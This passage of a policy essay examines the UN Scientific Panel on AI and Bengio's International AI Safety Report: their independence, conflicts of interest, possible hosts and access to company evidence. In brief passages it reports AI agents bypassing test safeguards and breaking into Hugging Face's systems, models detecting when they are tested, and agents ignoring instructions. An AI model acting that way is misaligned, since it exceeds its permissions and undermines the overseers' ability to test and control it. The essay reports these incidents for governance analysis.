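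The warning about legitimacy looks too strong so far. The panel won 117 votes without offering governments any control over its text, and many governments praised its independence. Its weakness is the opposition of the United States, where much of the most advanced AI is built, but government approval of the text would not necessarily have removed that opposition. The harder test will come when a government has to accept a finding that goes against its interests. The next report will go to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, a few months before the Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate.

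Not needing government approval does let the panel react quickly. In September 2026 it warned about AI agents that had bypassed safeguards during a security test, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

### Independence from companies and states

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel was asking the public to trust it without providing the information that would justify that trust. They said they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the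 members' integrity.

The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or the members' declarations of interest. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose their interests and requires donors' contributions to be public, but it does not require the panel to publish the members' declarations. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

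This matters in practice because of where some members work. Oweke counted four of the 40 whose main posts are at large US technology companies. Four is far from a majority, and the limit of two members per affiliation means that they must come from at least two companies. But they help to assess an industry that employs them, and a rule requiring disclosure does not specify when they should withdraw from a discussion.

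Ressa had addressed the issue in June, when the EU asked how the panel handled its members' links to technology companies and Pakistan called for safeguards. She distinguished legitimate interest in the panel's work from interference, and listed three safeguards: continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings. These may well prevent a company from learning what the panel is discussing or pressing it to change the text. They are less useful when a member sincerely shares an employer's view of what matters. Outsiders also cannot easily check how well the safeguards work.

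There is less reason to worry about governments' influence over the text of the panel's reports. The resolution gives states no role in filtering the reports, though Tucker and colleagues thought this was unclear, and the panel claims "full discretion" over the content. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government. However, some members do come from government, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The committee proposed by Morse and colleagues would have excluded anyone still working there.

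It is more reasonable to worry about the secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, to run it, and preferred to draw on several agencies. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The United Nations maintains that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three people who helped edit and draft the report answered to the panel on substance.

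Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's evidence. They observed that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models, yet relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This is partly unavoidable because companies have the best access to their systems, but the panel could have explained how it allowed for the bias. The report also doesn't show which points the members disagreed on. Ressa promised that dissent would stay visible, but the report mentions only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

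The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The article also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would give a government that disliked the panel's findings an easy reason to dismiss them, though they would not prove that anyone had altered a finding.

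The panel could fix some of this itself by publishing its methods, a record of its deliberations and the views of members who disagree. Tucker and colleagues also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members must withdraw, and a common fund so that no donor could link its money to a particular report. Those changes depend on the UN secretariat and member states. Bengio had ended his June briefing by asking the same governments to keep funding the panel's in-person meetings.

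## Who should run a yearly report on advanced AI, and on what evidence?

The 2024 paper called for a separate report on advanced AI, partly on the expectation that the UN's report would take years. The UN Scientific Panel then published its first report within four months of meeting. This weakens the case for a second report but does not settle the matter, because advanced AI changes so quickly that even a yearly report is soon out of date.

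### How fast a report ages

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. At those rates, the length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year, and about 1,250 to 262,000 over six years, a typical interval between full IPCC assessments.

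Suppose AI can complete a half-hour task when a report comes out. A year later, it could complete tasks of between about an hour and a half and four hours. At the slower of these rates, after six years it could complete tasks of about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last six years. The measure also covers only some kinds of software work, and danger does not rise in proportion to task length.

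Similarly, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour when the February 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore more than tripled in a year, which is close to the slower rate.

A report that governments negotiated over several years would therefore describe systems that few people still used. The UN panel can react much faster. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, assessed an incident from that July, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together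 in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The better argument for a separate report is now that it can cover advanced AI in more depth. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report has about 130 pages of main text on advanced AI, including eight on loss of control, while the UN panel's preliminary report covers seven fields in about 36 pages. The UN panel could write longer reports, but its 40 members would still have to divide their time between advanced AI and subjects such as health, education and languages.

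### Three possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues wanted the yearly report to have a permanent host, and they judged candidates by four criteria. The first is competence, which covers resources, connections, expertise and experience. The second is independence, which means drawing on many governments and companies without being controlled by any. The third is robustness, the ability to keep political and commercial disputes among the host's members or funders from distorting its work. The fourth is global inclusiveness, which requires support from a wide range of countries, including at least those that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI.

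| | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The AI safety institutes (AISIs) had close contact with the companies, and those in the UK and the United States had recruited excellent technical staff. However, they were young and differed widely in budget and mandate. Governments had set them up to be independent of companies, but they relied on those governments for funding. Pouget and colleagues thought serious disputes were unlikely in the institutes' network because it was small and focused on technical work. But its small membership, ten countries and the EU, was also its main weakness. China did not belong, and most countries would have no institute for the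 foreseeable future.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was a safer choice. It already published yearly expert reports such as its *Economic Outlook*, and it was piloting a system for companies to report how they managed the risks of advanced AI. But it generally decides by consensus, and its members had begun to disagree about advanced AI. Many countries also regard it as a club of rich nations. It has mechanisms for working with China, though China would probably not be an equal partner.

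The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, had the widest membership and the most distance from governments. One of its committees already coordinates Antarctic research on a model that could suit AI. Member countries provide the money and set the main directions, and scientists do the work. The council's drawbacks were that its funding often came project by project and that it might be in a weaker position when dealing with companies. The Antarctic example also shows that independent science can have little immediate effect, as governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

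Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications and did not choose among the candidates. The choice depends mostly on what the report lacks. The AISIs are attractive if it needs confidential test results. If it needs acceptance in both China and the United States, the Science Council looks better, but only if somebody guarantees the council's budget.

### Martinet on the AI safety institutes

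In July 2024, a month before the paper came out, Martinet and Variengien (2024) described three main functions for the AISIs in *AI Safety Institutes*: evaluating AI systems, supporting basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. They also thought the institutes could play a significant role in updating Bengio's report, by keeping it current with the latest research and tests. This proposal is more modest than having the AISIs host the report, and it would work with any host.

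They acknowledged that institutes may be unable to share test results, which can be commercially sensitive and can affect national security. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information from companies, while other institutes often depend on voluntary cooperation. For a thorough evaluation, testers may need more than the interface that customers use. They may need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings, or access to versions from before the company's final training. Many countries also cannot afford to compete with AI companies for staff.

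Martinet returned to the subject that December in a memo, written with seven co-authors, on another closed workshop. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarised the participants' views on what the institutes should do, and contributions to the international report were again among the topics. Because the memo reports a group discussion, the article with Variengien is better evidence of Martinet's own position.

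The AISIs have since moved away from the language of safety. The UK institute is now the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network later took a new name that emphasizes measurement and evaluation. The renamed institutes can still do useful work. The UK institute recently found that leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A yearly report needs measurements like this from testers who do not work for the developers.

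Access to models remains a problem even for this institute. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of the gaps in British regulation. Without such powers, an institute can contribute to a report only what companies agree to show it.

The network also had to decide who would coordinate it. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) compared a secretariat that rotated between countries, a permanent one in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN. Rotation would share influence but lose continuity. A permanent secretariat in one country would be stable but might look biased. An international organisation would have more legitimacy but move more slowly. The same choice applies to Bengio's report, which has so far relied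 mainly on one country.

### Bengio's report since 2025

The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described it as the work of 100 experts, backed by 30 countries, including China and the United States, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD. The government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and kept Bengio as chair for 2025.

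His team then concluded that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, so they published two shorter "key updates", on 15 October and 25 November 2025. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) summarises the November update, on safeguards. Sophisticated attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, given ten attempts. The number of companies with formal plans for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knew how well the plans worked.

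The second full edition followed in February 2026, before a summit in Delhi. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, while advisers nominated by governments gave only technical feedback. The AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, were among the writers, but Martinet was not.

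The 2026 edition partly follows the 2024 paper's advice. It has more specific forecasts and scenarios, which draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The independent writers kept editorial control, as Pouget and colleagues had wanted. The main recommendation not yet carried out is to find a permanent host with long-term funding. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a host or a date for a third edition, although private discussions may be under way.

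The lack of a date may only reflect the AI summit calendar. All the main editions have come out just before or at a summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). If the next edition also waits for the summit, the gap will be about 16 months. At the rates in the UN panel's report, the length of tasks would grow by a factor of 5 to 16 in that period. A permanent host could keep to a yearly schedule whatever the summit organisers decided, and key updates could fill the gap in the meantime.

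The summits have a similar weakness. In a July 2026 update to their memo, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had named hosts up to 2028 but still relied on an ad hoc secretariat, and they called for a more durable one. Martinet was again a co-author, this time with Bengio and two members of the secretariat at Mila for Bengio's report. Their argument about the summits applies just as well to the report.

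The biggest loss to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* since 2025 is the support of the United States. In July 2025, the report's list of advisers still included a nominee from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 edition listed the same 29 other countries, including China, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report. American researchers and companies still took part, so the report probably lost little expertise. The loss of legitimacy is greater, because the United States is one of the countries whose participation Pouget and colleagues considered the bare minimum.

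A new host might not bring the Americans back, since they withdrew from a report run by a close ally and voted against the membership of the UN panel. The argument that a small network of friendly governments would make the report more robust also looks weaker than it did in 2024. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests how hard it would be to find a host that both leading countries accept.

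### What the companies know

Whoever hosts the report, its writers will have trouble getting enough evidence, because companies hold much of the most useful data on advanced AI, including internal test results, usage statistics and records of harm caused by their systems. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition, but reviewers can correct mistakes without disclosing new information.

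Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders know this because the companies disclosed it. If another company had run a similar test and kept the result to itself, the report would not have included it.

Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries as a remedy. A company would give its data to a body that both industry and scientists trusted, which would filter, combine and anonymise the data before publishing them. For example, if four companies separately tested whether their models could break into a hospital's network, and three of the models succeeded, the intermediary could publish that number without naming the companies or describing the methods. Governments could encourage honest reporting with legal requirements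 or "safe harbour" rules, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose. AISIs looked well placed for the role of intermediary, though a company may be less open with an AISI that can also punish it.

The paper did not develop the idea much further. Anonymity works poorly when only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, because an informed reader can often guess which one a result describes. The intermediary can remove more detail to prevent this, but that makes the data less useful. Anonymity might work better for questions on which every company has something to report, such as how often its agents ignore instructions, than for a single alarming test result.

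Anthropic is one of two companies that have recently let outsiders see more. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

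OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. OpenAI has admitted a wider range of organisations than Anthropic, though the METR staff at Anthropic seem to see more of the company. Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that, shortly before the announcement, California had sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

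These private arrangements do not carry out the 2024 proposal. Each company agreed the terms for its own systems, and neither arrangement combines data from several companies or requires anyone to contribute data to an international report. Companies that have not invited evaluators in remain as closed as before. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it spot patterns that neither company sees alone, but confidentiality may prevent it from publishing a comparison.

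The arrangements could still help Bengio's writers, who can cite whatever the evaluators publish. Some people may do both jobs, since one writer of the 2026 edition works at the evaluator Apollo Research. That brings valuable experience but also a new potential conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Coordinating the two reports

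Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN's report and the yearly one to support each other but stay independent. The UN could sign a memorandum of understanding formally requesting the yearly report as a source for its own work. The two organisations could also hold joint events, observe each other's meetings and share some advisers or staff. But neither should have to wait for the other before publishing, and nobody should press the authors to make their findings match.

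Part of this has happened. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The UN also nominates one of the edition's advisers, who in July 2025 was Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy. His office now coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel, in turn, drew on Bengio's report for its account of AI's risks. The two reports have come out at different times, and there is no sign that either has delayed the other.

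In practice, the subjects overlap. Both reports describe models that can detect when someone is testing them, and both use the phrase "evidence dilemma". The UN panel then devoted its first brief to loss of control, which is central to Bengio's report. Some repetition is useful, because the panel can bring a finding to governments that had no part in Bengio's report. Repetition is harder to justify if both processes need the same experts and donors.

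Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other, which connects them more closely than any of the mechanisms in the 2024 paper would. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to contribute to both reports and thought this would help align priorities, but they did not discuss sharing a chair. The arrangement makes coordination easy because Bengio knows what each group is planning. But it also makes agreement between the reports weaker evidence than if separate people had reached the same conclusion, and it lets a government that distrusts Bengio dismiss both.

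His public advocacy makes this more likely. On 23 September 2026, two days after the UN panel published its brief, Bengio told governments that they faced an unprecedented threat and that AI companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Scientists are entitled to say such things in their own name, and the evidence may well support him. But both reports come with a promise not to prescribe policy, and a sceptical diplomat may not distinguish his advocacy from his careful work as co-chair.

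He shares control of the UN panel's reports with Ressa and the other members, but he has ultimate responsibility for the text of the International AI Safety Report. The simplest way to separate the two reports would therefore be to appoint a different chair for the Safety Report's next yearly edition. The series would lose some of its prestige and experience, but governments would get a second opinion more clearly independent of the first.
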